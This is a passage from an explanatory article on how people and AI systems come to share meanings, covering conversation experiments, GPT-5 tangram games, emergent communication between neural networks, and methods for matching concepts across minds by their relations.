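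The players could communicate only by moving a pen on a pad. Their drawings appeared on both screens but drifted downwards and quickly faded, so letters and pictures were unrecognisable. Players started with 50 points and needed 100 to finish. They gained two points for a win and lost four for a defeat. Players who did not communicate could expect to win half the rounds, so guessing soon used up their points.

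Nine of the ten pairs succeeded, taking 76 minutes on average, although one needed repeated hints from the experimenter. Eight of these pairs then played for five minutes without the pad and five minutes with it. They lost an average of 16.5 points without it and gained 22.5 with it, so they were relying on their signs.

Four pairs deliberately named the rooms. When both players were in the same room, one would make a sign, and the other could guess that it stood for something they could both see there. They then did the same in the other rooms. The remaining pairs learned more like Ann and Ben with their jars, by seeing a sign, making a move, and noticing where the partner turned up. The pairs who named the rooms finished in 15 to 48 minutes, while the others who succeeded took at least 80. The difference is large, but with so few pairs, the method may not be the only reason for it.

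In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for the room they were in and the room they meant to go to. The other kept trying to give the signs fixed meanings, but the first player did not take up these attempts. All the players could tell the four icons apart, so they already had concepts for the rooms. They still had to agree on whether a sign meant "I am here" or "I am going there". This problem could not come up in the game with jars, because its rules determined what each word was about.

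### Three explanations

Clark explains these results by proposing that partners share responsibility for making sure they understand each other, and try to do it with as little combined effort as possible. The director doesn't know what the matcher will find clear, so it is usually quicker to say something rough and let her improve it than to compose a perfect description. Once both have accepted a description, it becomes part of their common ground and they can use it again with little effort.

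In 2004 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that partners converge largely through *priming*, the tendency to reuse a word or sentence pattern one has just heard. Priming is automatic, so the speaker need not think about what the partner knows. They also argued that it spreads, so that people who use the same words come to think about the situation in the same way. *The Challenge of Dialogue* describes two maze players who start with different ideas of where one of them is and end up agreeing on her position and how to describe it.

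Robert Hawkins and his colleagues offered a third explanation in 2023, based on Bayesian inference, a rule for changing one's beliefs in proportion to the evidence. On their account, people are unsure what their partner's words mean and learn this as they go along. Suppose a director thinks there is a 60% chance that the matcher will connect "skater" with the right figure. If she does, she will choose that figure 95% of the time, and if she does not, she will still hit on it 20% of the time. He says "skater" and she chooses correctly. The chance that she understands the word as he does is now

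(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.57 ÷ 0.65,

or about 88%. After another success it is about 97%, so he can safely drop the rest of his description. He also learns a little about how people in general would understand the word, so he will be slightly more confident with his next partner.

Several experiments suggest that priming alone does not explain how partners agree on a description. In 1989 Michael Schober and Clark had people listen to tangram conversations and try to arrange the figures themselves. These overhearers heard every word the matchers heard but made more mistakes. The joint-effort account explains this easily, because only the matchers could stop the director and ask questions. Pickering and Garrod could reply that the overhearers never spoke, so they missed the priming that comes from speaking.

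Changing the speaker provides a more direct test. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan had a speaker and a listener settle on an expression for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one referred to the object, using either the agreed expression or a different one, such as "the silver pipe". Listeners took longer to find the object when their original partner used a different expression than when a new speaker did. Priming alone cannot explain this, because listeners had not heard the different expression from either speaker before. They presumably expected their partner to keep to the pact, and wondered whether the new words meant another object.

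But listeners understood the old expression about as quickly from the newcomer as from their partner, which is what one would expect if they simply remembered the words. (When Edmundo Kronmüller and Dale Barr combined the results of many such experiments in 2015, they did find some advantage for the original speaker.)

Yoon, in *Adjusting Conceptual Pacts in Three-Party Conversation*, found that speakers also take newcomers into account. When two partners had settled on terms and a third person who did not know those terms joined them, speakers used longer and more hesitant descriptions. In one experiment, the original listeners' eye movements showed no sign that they expected the change, but in a stronger test these listeners did stop expecting the old terms.

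Convergence also appears not to depend entirely on deliberate effort. In 2006 Melissa Duff and her colleagues had four people with severe amnesia play a tangram game, each with a partner they knew well. The descriptions given by the people with amnesia became shorter about as quickly as those of people with normal memories. Their partners could remember the earlier rounds, but the people with amnesia apparently learned the short descriptions without being able to recall how they had agreed on them.

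Priming also does not easily explain why the maze players changed their schemes. In the first game, nine players mostly described the maze as a collection of shapes and four as a grid. In the second game, two mostly used shapes and eleven a grid. If people only repeated what they had just heard, the schemes that were common at the start should have stayed common. The players seem to have changed to schemes that were harder to set up but quicker to use, as one would expect if they were trying to save effort.

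Deciding between joint effort and Bayesian inference is harder, because both imply that people keep track of what a particular partner understands. The best evidence for the Bayesian account comes from groups of four in which everyone played with each of the others in turn. Hawkins and his colleagues found that people went back to longer descriptions whenever they changed partners, but the increase became smaller each time. Clark could say that the players had begun to treat some descriptions as common ground for the whole group, but his theory does not predict how quickly this should happen. But the Bayesian account deals mainly with how people learn from a partner's responses, and less with how a matcher comes up with "the guy pointing to the left". The two explanations are probably compatible, since people who want to save effort need some way of estimating what their partner will understand.

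### GPT-5 plays with tangrams

Language models that process images can play these games too. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 42 pairs of people from an earlier experiment. The researchers had also tried GPT-4o, which often gave the answer away, and Llama 3.2 Vision, which could not reliably read the labels on the pieces.

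Both players saw a board of 20 coloured pieces. One described a piece for the other to find, and they swapped roles after each correct answer. Each copy of GPT-5 had access to everything the pair had written and seen in earlier rounds. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| | Pairs of people | Pairs of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per correct answer, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
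| Turns per correct answer, all rounds | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Average length of a turn | about 7 tokens | about 59 tokens |
| Content words per round late in the game, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

People started with a lot of discussion and ended with names such as "the batman". GPT-5 gave detailed geometrical descriptions from the first round to the last. These descriptions usually worked, but they became less reliable as the game went on.

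The two copies in a GPT-5 pair also used much of the same wording, which might look like a pact. But two copies of the same model could easily describe a piece in the same words without having learned anything from each other. Wang and colleagues checked this by constructing pairs of players who had never met:

1. They took a round in which one pair discussed a certain piece.
2. They looked for a round in which another pair discussed the same piece at about the same stage of the game, if possible with the same number of turns and the same result.
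3. They compared the wording of a player from one pair with that of a player from the other, as if the two had been partners.

Both players in a constructed pair had played the game, but not with each other. If partners use the same words because of what they have said to each other, the overlap should mostly disappear in these pairs.

Among people, about one turn in five between real partners contained wording that both used, and the odds of this were almost seven times higher than in the constructed pairs. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9% between real partners and 98.2% in the constructed pairs. Its wording evidently came mostly from the pieces and the model's training rather than the conversation.

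These percentages are so close to 100% that a small effect of working together would hardly be visible. When the researchers measured how much shared wording a pair used in each round, they found a modest difference between partners and strangers. GPT-5 also had less opportunity to form pacts, because the researchers stopped a game as soon as a player gave away a label. GPT-5 pairs therefore mentioned each piece only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Wang and colleagues reply that people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while GPT-5 had hardly done so.

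Nobody told the people or GPT-5 to be brief. The people still had a reason to be, because talking takes time and effort, but nothing in the game gave GPT-5 a reason to write less. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 did not form pacts spontaneously, but not whether it could have formed them under pressure to be brief.

Other models behaved similarly. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. Pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% correct over six rounds, but pairs of models did not form comparable conventions. By contrast, the populations of models whose instructions directly rewarded agreement quickly agreed on a letter. All the models in these tangram experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

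### Rewarding success and brevity

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to form conventions by giving them an incentive to be brief. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, and repeated some tests with Pixtral 12B. The model described one of four pictures to a listener, which was another model during training. Each picture came up five times in a game.

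Each time, the speaker model produced four possible descriptions, and the listener guessed a picture from each. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that was longer or failed. They never rewarded it for using fewer words than in an earlier round. Suppose that "man flying a red kite" works the first time and "red" does not. Later in the game, the listener has seen the longer description and learned which picture it went with, so "red" may be enough. If it is, the training favours "red", and the speaker learns to use what the two have already said.

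The trained model also worked with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end of a game, people also responded faster to this model than to versions without the same training.

The reward had to include both success and brevity. A model trained only for success repeated its long descriptions, and its messages to people became 7% longer over a game with photographs. A model trained only for brevity wrote short messages, but a GPT-5-mini listener did little better than guess. Pixtral also learned to shorten its messages, though less than Gemma did, going from about 9 words to just under 8.

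These results fit Clark's view that partners shorten their descriptions to save effort, since the models began to do so when long messages were penalized. But the human listeners could only click on a picture, so when the model's description was poor, they could not suggest a better one the way the matcher did with "the guy pointing to the left".

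## When communication succeeds although the meanings differ

In most of the experiments on conversation, researchers counted a description as understood if the listener chose the right thing. That is usually reasonable, but speaker and listener can pick out the same thing for different reasons, as Ann and Ben do with the red ball.

### Pseudo-concepts

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children and adults understand each other for years while meaning different things by the same words. His main evidence, in chapter 5 of *Thinking and Speech* (1934), came from an experiment with more than 300 children, adolescents and adults. His colleagues gave each participant a set of blocks of different colours, shapes and sizes, with a nonsense word written under each one. The experimenter turned over one block and asked the participant to collect the others with the same word. After each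 attempt, the experimenter turned over another block as a correction. In a later version of the test, "mur" is the word for tall, narrow blocks of any colour or shape.

Young children often changed their principle as they went along. A child who started with a yellow triangle might add other blocks with corners, notice that one of them was blue, and continue with blue circles. Others collected all the triangles, as an adult would after guessing that the word meant "triangle". Vygotsky thought many of these children had no general idea of a triangle and had only matched each block to the first by how it looked. He called the result a *pseudo-concept*.

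Vygotsky argued that pseudo-concepts are common in everyday life because children do not decide for themselves which things a word covers. Adults call certain animals dogs and the child learns to do the same, so they can talk about the same animals while thinking of them differently. He compared the child and adult to two people talking about Napoleon, one thinking of him as the victor at Jena and the other as the loser at Waterloo.

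Towsey and Macdonald (2009), in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in Johannesburg aged 3 to 76 and explained how to tell a pseudo-concept from a concept. Suppose someone has collected all the triangles, and the experimenter turns one over to reveal a different word. A person who was testing the idea of a triangle concludes that the word has nothing to do with shape and clears all the triangles away. A person with a pseudo-concept removes only that block and insists that the rest still belong together because they are the same shape.

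Scores rose with age, most steeply between the 11-year-olds and the 15-year-olds. Towsey and Macdonald take this to confirm Vygotsky's view that true concepts appear only in adolescence. But the test requires a child to combine two features and remember several failed guesses, so she could do badly even if her concepts of dogs and triangles were good. There is also evidence that much younger children look beyond appearances. In 1986 Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman told four-year-olds how a tropical fish breathes and how a dolphin breathes, then asked how a shark that looked more like the dolphin breathes. The children knew that the shark was a fish, and they mostly answered that it breathed like the tropical fish.

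Vygotsky was probably wrong about the age, but he was right that two people can group the same things by different principles. Their concepts match only if they also support the same inferences, and the turned-over triangle shows when they do not.

### Two agents in separate rooms

Hidden misunderstandings are easier to study in simulated agents, because a researcher can check what each agent would do with any signal. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put two such agents in separate rooms to represent partners who perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver cannot see the light but can open or close a switch. Each colour has one correct action, and neither agent knows which it is.

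If the receiver does the right thing, both agents gain a point, and otherwise both lose one. The sender never finds out what the receiver did, and the receiver never finds out what colour the light was. Each agent is the sender in some games and the receiver in others, and records how much reward each use of a signal has brought, much as Ann and Ben did with the tickets in their jars.

Imagine Ann and Ben playing this game, with a switch that should be open for red and closed for green. They might settle into these habits:

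| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Says for red | bim | dax |
| Says for green | dax | bim |
| On hearing "bim" | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| On hearing "dax" | opens the switch | closes the switch |

Ann and Ben win every game. When Ann sees red, she says "bim" and Ben opens the switch, and when Ben sees red, he says "dax" and Ann opens it. But Ann closes the switch when she hears "bim", so she would be wrong every time if she had to act on her own signals. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a *successful misunderstanding*. It could also mislead Ann about the world, because if she assumed that Ben used "bim" for red as she does, she would conclude that the switch should be closed for red.

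The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times. After 10,000 games, the pairs were winning almost every game, but on average they interpreted the signals alike only about half the time. In about 40% of runs, the sender would always have done what the receiver did, and in another 40% it never would have. The researchers then added a third agent and had all three play another 10,000 games. They also tried two kinds of group that started with three agents. In the table, a reward of 1 means the agents won every game, and an alignment of 1 means they interpreted every signal alike.

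| First 10,000 games | Reward | Alignment | What changed | Reward after 10,000 more | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third agent joined | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three agents who all talked to one another | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joined | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never talked to each other | 0.99 | 0.68 | Those two began to talk | 0.71 | 0.76 |

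Since a loss subtracts a point, an average reward of 0.80 means winning about nine games in ten. Pairs that had understood each other later won nearly every game with the newcomer, so most of the losses came from pairs that had not. By then these agents had been rewarded thousands of times for their habits and had stopped experimenting. A more flexible learner might have recovered.

Kondylidis and colleagues believed that nobody had tested this before, but Graesser, Cho and Kiela's *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) was a close precedent. In that study, two neural networks saw different halves of a picture, exchanged messages, and then had to choose the right caption from ten. Two networks that had learned together did well with each other, but each did no better than chance when paired with itself. Networks that had learned in groups of three or more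 did as well with themselves as with their partners.

In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one network had a fruit, the other had two tools, and they had to work out which tool was better for the fruit. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that the networks took both roles equally. They still developed a different code for each direction of communication.

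### Why a third agent helps

A little algebra explains these results. Let f_A be the rule by which Ann turns what she sees into a signal, and g_A the rule by which she turns a signal into an act. Ben's rules are f_B and g_B, and r is the rule that gives the right act for each state. Assume that there are as many signals as states, and a different right act for each state. If g_B∘f_A stands for Ann signalling and Ben acting on it, the two win every game as long as

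g_B∘f_A = r and g_A∘f_B = r.

The first condition ties Ben's acts to Ann's signals, and the second ties Ann's acts to Ben's signals. Neither constrains g_A∘f_A, which is what Ann would do in response to her own signals. Ben can therefore use any code, whatever Ann's is, provided each learns to act on the other's signals. With n states there are n! (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1) possible codes. If all were equally likely, Ann and Ben would use the same one with probability 1/n!. This probability is 1/2 for two states, close to the 0.48 in the simulations, and 1/6 for three.

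Now suppose Carol joins, and all three talk to one another:

1. Carol has to act rightly on the signals of both the others, so g_C∘f_A = r and g_C∘f_B = r.
2. Every state needs a different act and there are no spare signals, so exactly one signal leads Carol to each act.
3. Ann and Ben must therefore both use that signal for the state in question, which means that f_A = f_B.
4. Ann already acts rightly on Ben's signals, and they are the same as hers, so g_A∘f_A = r.

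The same reasoning applies to any two of the three. It rules out fewer differences if there are spare signals, because Ann could say "bim" for red while Ben says "wug", and Carol could learn both. Ann and Ben still could not use the same signal for different states, since Carol could not respond correctly to both. But Ann might not understand her own words if nobody else ever said them to her.

The argument also fails if Ann and Ben talk to Carol but never to each other. They must still use the same signals, because Carol has to understand both, and they must react to signals in the same way, because both have to understand Carol. But they need not use the same signals as Carol. If she uses the opposite code, Ann and Ben will agree completely on what to say and how to respond, yet misunderstand every signal the first time they talk to each other.

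Adding more agents does not help if the gap remains. Kondylidis and colleagues repeated the experiment with four agents in two groups, where each agent talked only to the other group. In about half the runs, the agents reached the maximum reward through successful misunderstandings. Alignment was 0.86 within the groups but only 0.64 overall.

The researchers conclude that a shared code requires at least three agents who can all talk to one another. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Five agents in a ring, each talking only to its two neighbours, would also need a common code to win every game. Any two agents with a neighbour in common must use the same signals, and going round a ring of five in steps of two eventually reaches everyone. In a ring of four, steps of two reach only half the agents, so the two halves need not share a code.

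All of this assumes that the agents divide the world into the same states. Carol would be no help with "bim" if the bag only ever held the red ball and the blue cube, because all three players could win every game whether she sorted by colour or by shape.

### Networks that could communicate about noise

Two neural networks can also communicate successfully while dividing up the world quite differently from people. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a game in which both networks receive the same two photographs, each showing a different kind of thing. The sender is told which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, which the receiver uses to pick the target. The networks learned to do this almost perfectly, but their success doesn't show that the symbols stood for kinds of thing, such as beavers.

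The researchers tested this by measuring how similarly each network represented different photographs. The pattern of similarities was almost the same in the sender and the receiver, with a correlation of 0.98. But it had a correlation of only 0.33 with the pattern in the image-recognition network that had supplied their input. In the sender's representations, two photographs of avocados had become very different, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had become almost the same.

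Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The networks still chose the right image 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. The networks trained on this version were right 83% of the time with photographs and 87% with noise.

Success with noise does not by itself show that the networks had no concept of a beaver, because someone who knows what a beaver is could also learn to say which of two patches of noise is darker. The changes in similarity are better evidence that the networks lacked such concepts, since a network that had learned to recognise avocados should not have made its representations of two avocados less similar. A person who watched the networks play with photographs could easily have misunderstood what they were communicating,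 even though they communicated successfully with each other.

Later work found a way to prevent this. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, had networks find one picture among 128, where guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. Networks that saw identical copies of the target were right 91% of the time with photographs and 43% with noise. The researchers then trained other networks on randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred pictures, so that the sender and receiver saw different versions. These networks were right 82% of the time with photographs but 0.8% with noise, and people could partly make sense of their symbols. Seeing different photographs had not been enough in the earlier game, so the much larger choice of pictures may have mattered too.

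Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that picking out a target does not require sensible categories. Suppose Ann has three words for the nine objects on her table, each covering three objects. She names one object, and Ben has to choose between it and a second one drawn at random from the same nine, possibly the same object again. He can go wrong only if both have the same word, which happens a third of the time, and he then guesses wrong half the time. He therefore fails in one sixth of rounds, whichever three objects each word covers. Ann and Ben would do equally well if she grouped the objects by colour, by shape or at random, as long as he had learned her groups.

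The result is different if Ben has to reconstruct the object from the word alone and scores more the closer he comes. He then does best if each word covers similar things. Ben Zion and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that in every optimal code for this task, things with the same word are on average more alike than things chosen at random. This rules out assigning words by lot, but it doesn't determine whether words should group things by colour or by shape if both count equally.

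They also trained networks on images of simple shapes. When networks learned to reconstruct the images, those with the same message varied 48% less than images in random groups of the same sizes. For networks that learned to pick a target, the figure was 18%, so their categories were not completely arbitrary in practice.

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, found that networks with different designs could also learn a shared code for referring to objects, and that a network that joined later learned it very easily. But how much they can share seems to depend on how differently they perceive things.

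In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026), pairs of neural networks proposed picture captions to each other in invented symbols. The listener tended to accept a caption if it fitted the listener's view of the picture better than the listener's own caption did. When the two networks' visual systems differed moderately, they shared fewer captions, but these were just as specific. When the systems differed more, the captions also became vaguer and fitted one network's visual system better than the other's. More generally, the codes that neural networks develop still often differ systematically from human language (*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, 2026).

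### Differences that could never show

Locke imagined a mismatch that, unlike those described so far, no test could reveal. In Book 2 of the *Essay*, he supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would sort flowers the same way. Neither could discover the difference, because nobody can have another person's experiences. Locke doubted that people differ like this, but thought they would use the words the same way even if they did.

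This is awkward for his own theory, because if a word stands for an idea in the speaker's mind, the two men mean different things by "blue" even though they could never misunderstand each other.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, so each person knows what a beetle is only from looking in their own. The boxes might all contain different things, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if people still had a use for the word "beetle", they would not be using it to name the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how they used the word. He was arguing against the idea that people learn what "pain" means simply by attending to their own sensations.

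Wittgenstein's beetle-in-a-box argument is convincing about how people can share a word, but it does not show that everyone's box contains the same thing. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that if a person's colours were swapped overnight, she would notice, because grass would look the way tomatoes used to. If that makes sense, two people could presumably have differed in this way all along.

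They would then have different experiences of blue. But if a concept is a capacity to pick things out and reason about them, their concepts of blue would match, because they would agree about every case and every inference. (A real swap might well leave some trace, since the relations between colours are not perfectly symmetrical.)

Ann and Ben's misunderstanding about the lights is different because it can be detected even if they never meet anyone else. Ann would close the switch if she heard her own signal for red, so giving her that signal would reveal the mismatch.

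### Looking for a hidden mismatch

One way to try it is to have Ann and Ben each act on signals they sent themselves. Taking turns is not enough, because they have been doing that all along. Graesser and colleagues made each network play against itself. With people, an experimenter could record a player's instructions and later have the same player carry them out. This would expose the misunderstanding about the switch, but not the one about "bim", because Ben uses the word consistently for balls.

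A new partner can also expose a code that works only between two people, provided that the partner has not already learned to treat the two differently. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest using three agents as a test team. Once the three succeed with one another in every situation, any other agent that succeeds with one of them probably shares their code. The algebra above implies that the newcomer should have to succeed as both sender and receiver, because success in one role does not test the other.

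Someone has to try new cases to find out whether two people divide up the world differently. The new cases were the noise images for the neural networks and the turned-over triangle for Vygotsky's blocks. Towsey and Macdonald also asked people to apply the words they had learned to glasses and candles.

Comparing answers on a few random cases will often reveal that two people mean different things by a word. Ann and Ben disagree about four of the nine objects, so if they compare answers on three different objects chosen at random, they have about a 12% chance (5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7) of finding no disagreement. Rarer differences are much harder to catch this way. If two people disagree about only one case in a hundred, they have about a 37% chance of finding no disagreement in 100 random checks.

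It is usually quicker to think of another meaning the word might have, and then find a case that fits only one of the two meanings. For "bim", a blue ball would be such a case. People seldom look for these cases, partly because, as Marti and colleagues found, they overestimate how many others share their concepts.

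## How concepts in two minds can be matched by their relations

To compare Ann's concepts with Ben's, an observer first has to know which of her concepts corresponds to which of his. The observer can usually match them using a word or an object that both people know. Without either, it can be enough to know how similar each person finds their own concepts to one another, if those similarities form much the same pattern in both people.

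### Four concepts and no shared names

Ann rates how different four animals are from one another, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ben does the same in a language the observer does not understand, so the observer labels his four words P, Q, R and S. The table lists each person's ratings from smallest to largest.

| Ann's pair | Difference | Ben's pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1 | P, R | 2 |
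| dog, cat | 3 | R, S | 3 |
| wolf, cat | 4 | P, S | 5 |
| cat, goldfish | 6 | Q, S | 6 |
| dog, goldfish | 7 | Q, R | 7 |
| wolf, goldfish | 8 | P, Q | 8 |

Q is far from everything else, so it is probably the goldfish. S is the closest to Q, so it should be the cat, which is the closest to the goldfish. R is closer to S than P is, so R should be the dog and P the wolf. There are 24 ways to pair the four concepts. With this pairing, the two sets of ratings differ by a total of 2 points. The total is 6 for the next best pairing, which swaps the dog and the wolf, and at least 8 for all the others.

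The method fails if the pattern is too regular. Suppose the concepts are the four seasons, and both people put neighbouring seasons at a distance of 1 and opposite ones at 2. The observer can pair Ann's spring with any of Ben's four seasons, and then her summer with either neighbour of that season. This gives eight pairings that fit perfectly, including one that pairs Ann's summer with Ben's winter.

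Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, show why no better method could choose among these. Let D_A(i, j) be the distance between Ann's concepts i and j, and let π(i) be the concept of Ben's that the observer pairs with i. The mismatch is

L(π) = Σ [D_A(i, j) − D_B(π(i), π(j))]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of concepts. If Ann can rearrange her concepts without changing any distance, then rearranging them before pairing them with Ben's only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The mismatch stays the same, so the distances cannot show which pairing is right.

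The nine objects on Ann's table have the same problem. Suppose she and Ben both put two objects at a distance of 1 if they share a colour or a shape, and at 2 if they share neither. Then 72 pairings preserve every distance, and half of them match Ann's colours with Ben's shapes. If the observer learns that both use the same word for the red ball, eight pairings remain, and four of these still swap colour and shape.

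### Finding the pairing with and without outside help

With 15 concepts there are more than a trillion possible pairings, so it is impractical to try them all. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, described an algorithm called ABSURDIST that finds a pairing gradually. It keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pair of one concept from each person:

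1. All the scores start near 0.5.
2. A pair's score rises if its two concepts have similar distances to other concepts. The algorithm gives most weight to other concepts that it is already pairing with each other.
3. The score falls if either concept has another strong candidate.
4. After several thousand repetitions, the algorithm accepts the pairs that score above 0.55.

The change in a pair's score depends on αE + βR − χI. E is any outside evidence that the two concepts match, such as a shared label, R is the agreement in distances, and I is the competition from other pairs. The weights α, β and χ set how much each term counts. If α is zero, the concepts are matched by their relations alone.

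To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random in a square, copied them, and shifted each copy slightly. With shifts of about 0.3% and no outside help, the algorithm paired all the points correctly in fewer than half of the tests with three points, but in 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. More points create more opportunities for mistakes, but each point also has more relations that distinguish it from the others.

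Performance dropped quickly as the shifts grew. With shifts of 0.6%, the algorithm paired all 15 points correctly only 17% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but two people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6%. Fifteen random points are usually much further apart than these shifts, so the distances probably still determined the right pairing and the algorithm failed to find it.

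Outside evidence greatly improved the matching. In the tests with 15 points and shifts of 0.6%, the algorithm found 31% of the correct pairs on average without such evidence. When the researchers gave one correct pair a high starting score, the average rose well above 36%, because that pair helped the algorithm find others. Adding one correct pair without affecting the rest would have raised it only to about 36%. In another experiment, relations alone worked better than outside evidence alone, and using both worked best.

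Goldstone and Rogosky meant this partly as a reply to Fodor's argument that concepts can be similar only if some are identical. The algorithm doesn't need any identical concepts because it compares only distances. But it relies on both people's distances measuring the same kind of similarity. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that a successful pairing doesn't reveal what the paired concepts are about. If Ann's animals were also unnamed, the observer could pair her wolf with P without knowing that either was a wolf.

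### Matching colours without their names

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied this idea to judgements of colour. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision how different the two colours in a pair looked. Most of the atypical group probably had some form of red-green colour blindness. The 93 colours made thousands of pairs, but nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time.

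They then compared two such groups using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. This method searches for the pairing that best preserves the distances within each group, and it can divide a colour's match among several candidates. The researchers withheld the colours' identities from the method and used them only afterwards, to check whether it had paired each colour with itself. The table gives averages over 20 comparisons of each kind, except for the correlations, which come from one example of each.

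| Groups compared | Best match was the same colour | Same colour among the top five | Correlation between the groups' distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Both atypical | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| One of each | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | |

Many of the 93 colours were nearly alike, so 51% is a better result than it sounds. The method's wrong matches were usually to neighbouring shades.

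The correlation between the typical and atypical groups was 0.66, which would ordinarily suggest that they saw colours in much the same way. But that calculation assumes that each colour for one group corresponds to the same colour for the other. Without this assumption, the method could hardly match the colours, probably because reds and greens were close together for the atypical groups and far apart for the typical ones.

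The study does not show that any two individuals would match, because averaging the answers of 128 people removes many of the differences between them. The researchers estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements for a reliable individual comparison. A match also does not settle Locke's puzzle about whether the same flower might look different to two people. Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They had earlier matched people's colours with those of large language models in the same way, without concluding that the models experience colour. The philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar objection in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*.

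Successful matching also depends on which colours the researchers choose. In one standard model of colour, nine evenly spaced hues of equal brightness and saturation form a regular ring. Xu and Kanan could rotate this ring without changing the distances between hues, so the distances were not enough to determine which hue matched which, and searching 64 times as hard barely helped. People's judgements of the same nine hues were irregular enough to match because people find some steps between them larger than others.

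Xu and Kanan also tested 93 representations taken from computer vision models. They split the units of each representation in half and tried to match the colours between the halves. The result was badly wrong 75% of the time with the nine hues, but only 2% of the time with nine colours chosen to form an irregular pattern. To match two minds, an observer should therefore vary the brightness and saturation of the colours as well as their hue.

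### Translating between text embeddings

Computer programs can turn texts into embeddings, as Vera's network did with pictures. Two programs may both place similar texts close together, but their embeddings of the same text can contain completely different numbers. Translating between them normally requires embeddings of the same texts from both programs.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without such pairs. They took embeddings of a million short texts from one program and of a million different texts from another, and trained a neural network called vec2vec to translate between them. The training encouraged three things:

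- The translated embeddings should look like genuine ones. A second network tried to tell the two apart, and vec2vec learned to fool it.
- Translating an embedding into the other program's numbers and back should return the original.
- Texts should remain as close together or as far apart as they were before.

The researchers then translated an embedding and looked for its closest match among 8,192 genuine embeddings from the other program. Some pairs of programs with the same basic design were so alike that this worked without translation. For the 14 pairs with different designs, the closest match was the right text 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about 0% without translation. In the pair the researchers studied most closely, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when they left out either the second or the third requirement.

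This is much stronger evidence than an experiment with random points, but vec2vec needs a lot of data. In one test, it was right 81% of the time after training on 50,000 embeddings from one of the programs, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear transformations, which can rotate or stretch a space but not bend it.

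Vec2vec had learned from questions and Wikipedia articles. With medical records, it got between 1% and 60% right for the same 14 pairs. When translating from CLIP, a model that had learned partly from images, to text-only programs, it got up to 72% right, but close to zero for some of them.

Jha and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective converge on a universal structure. Their results support this for ordinary English text. But the networks had presumably learned from much of the same writing, so they are more like two people who have read the same books than two minds with nothing in common.

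### Do neural networks converge?

The broader idea comes from a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who called it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's view that ordinary things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Huh and colleagues suggested that different networks are approaching one representation of reality.

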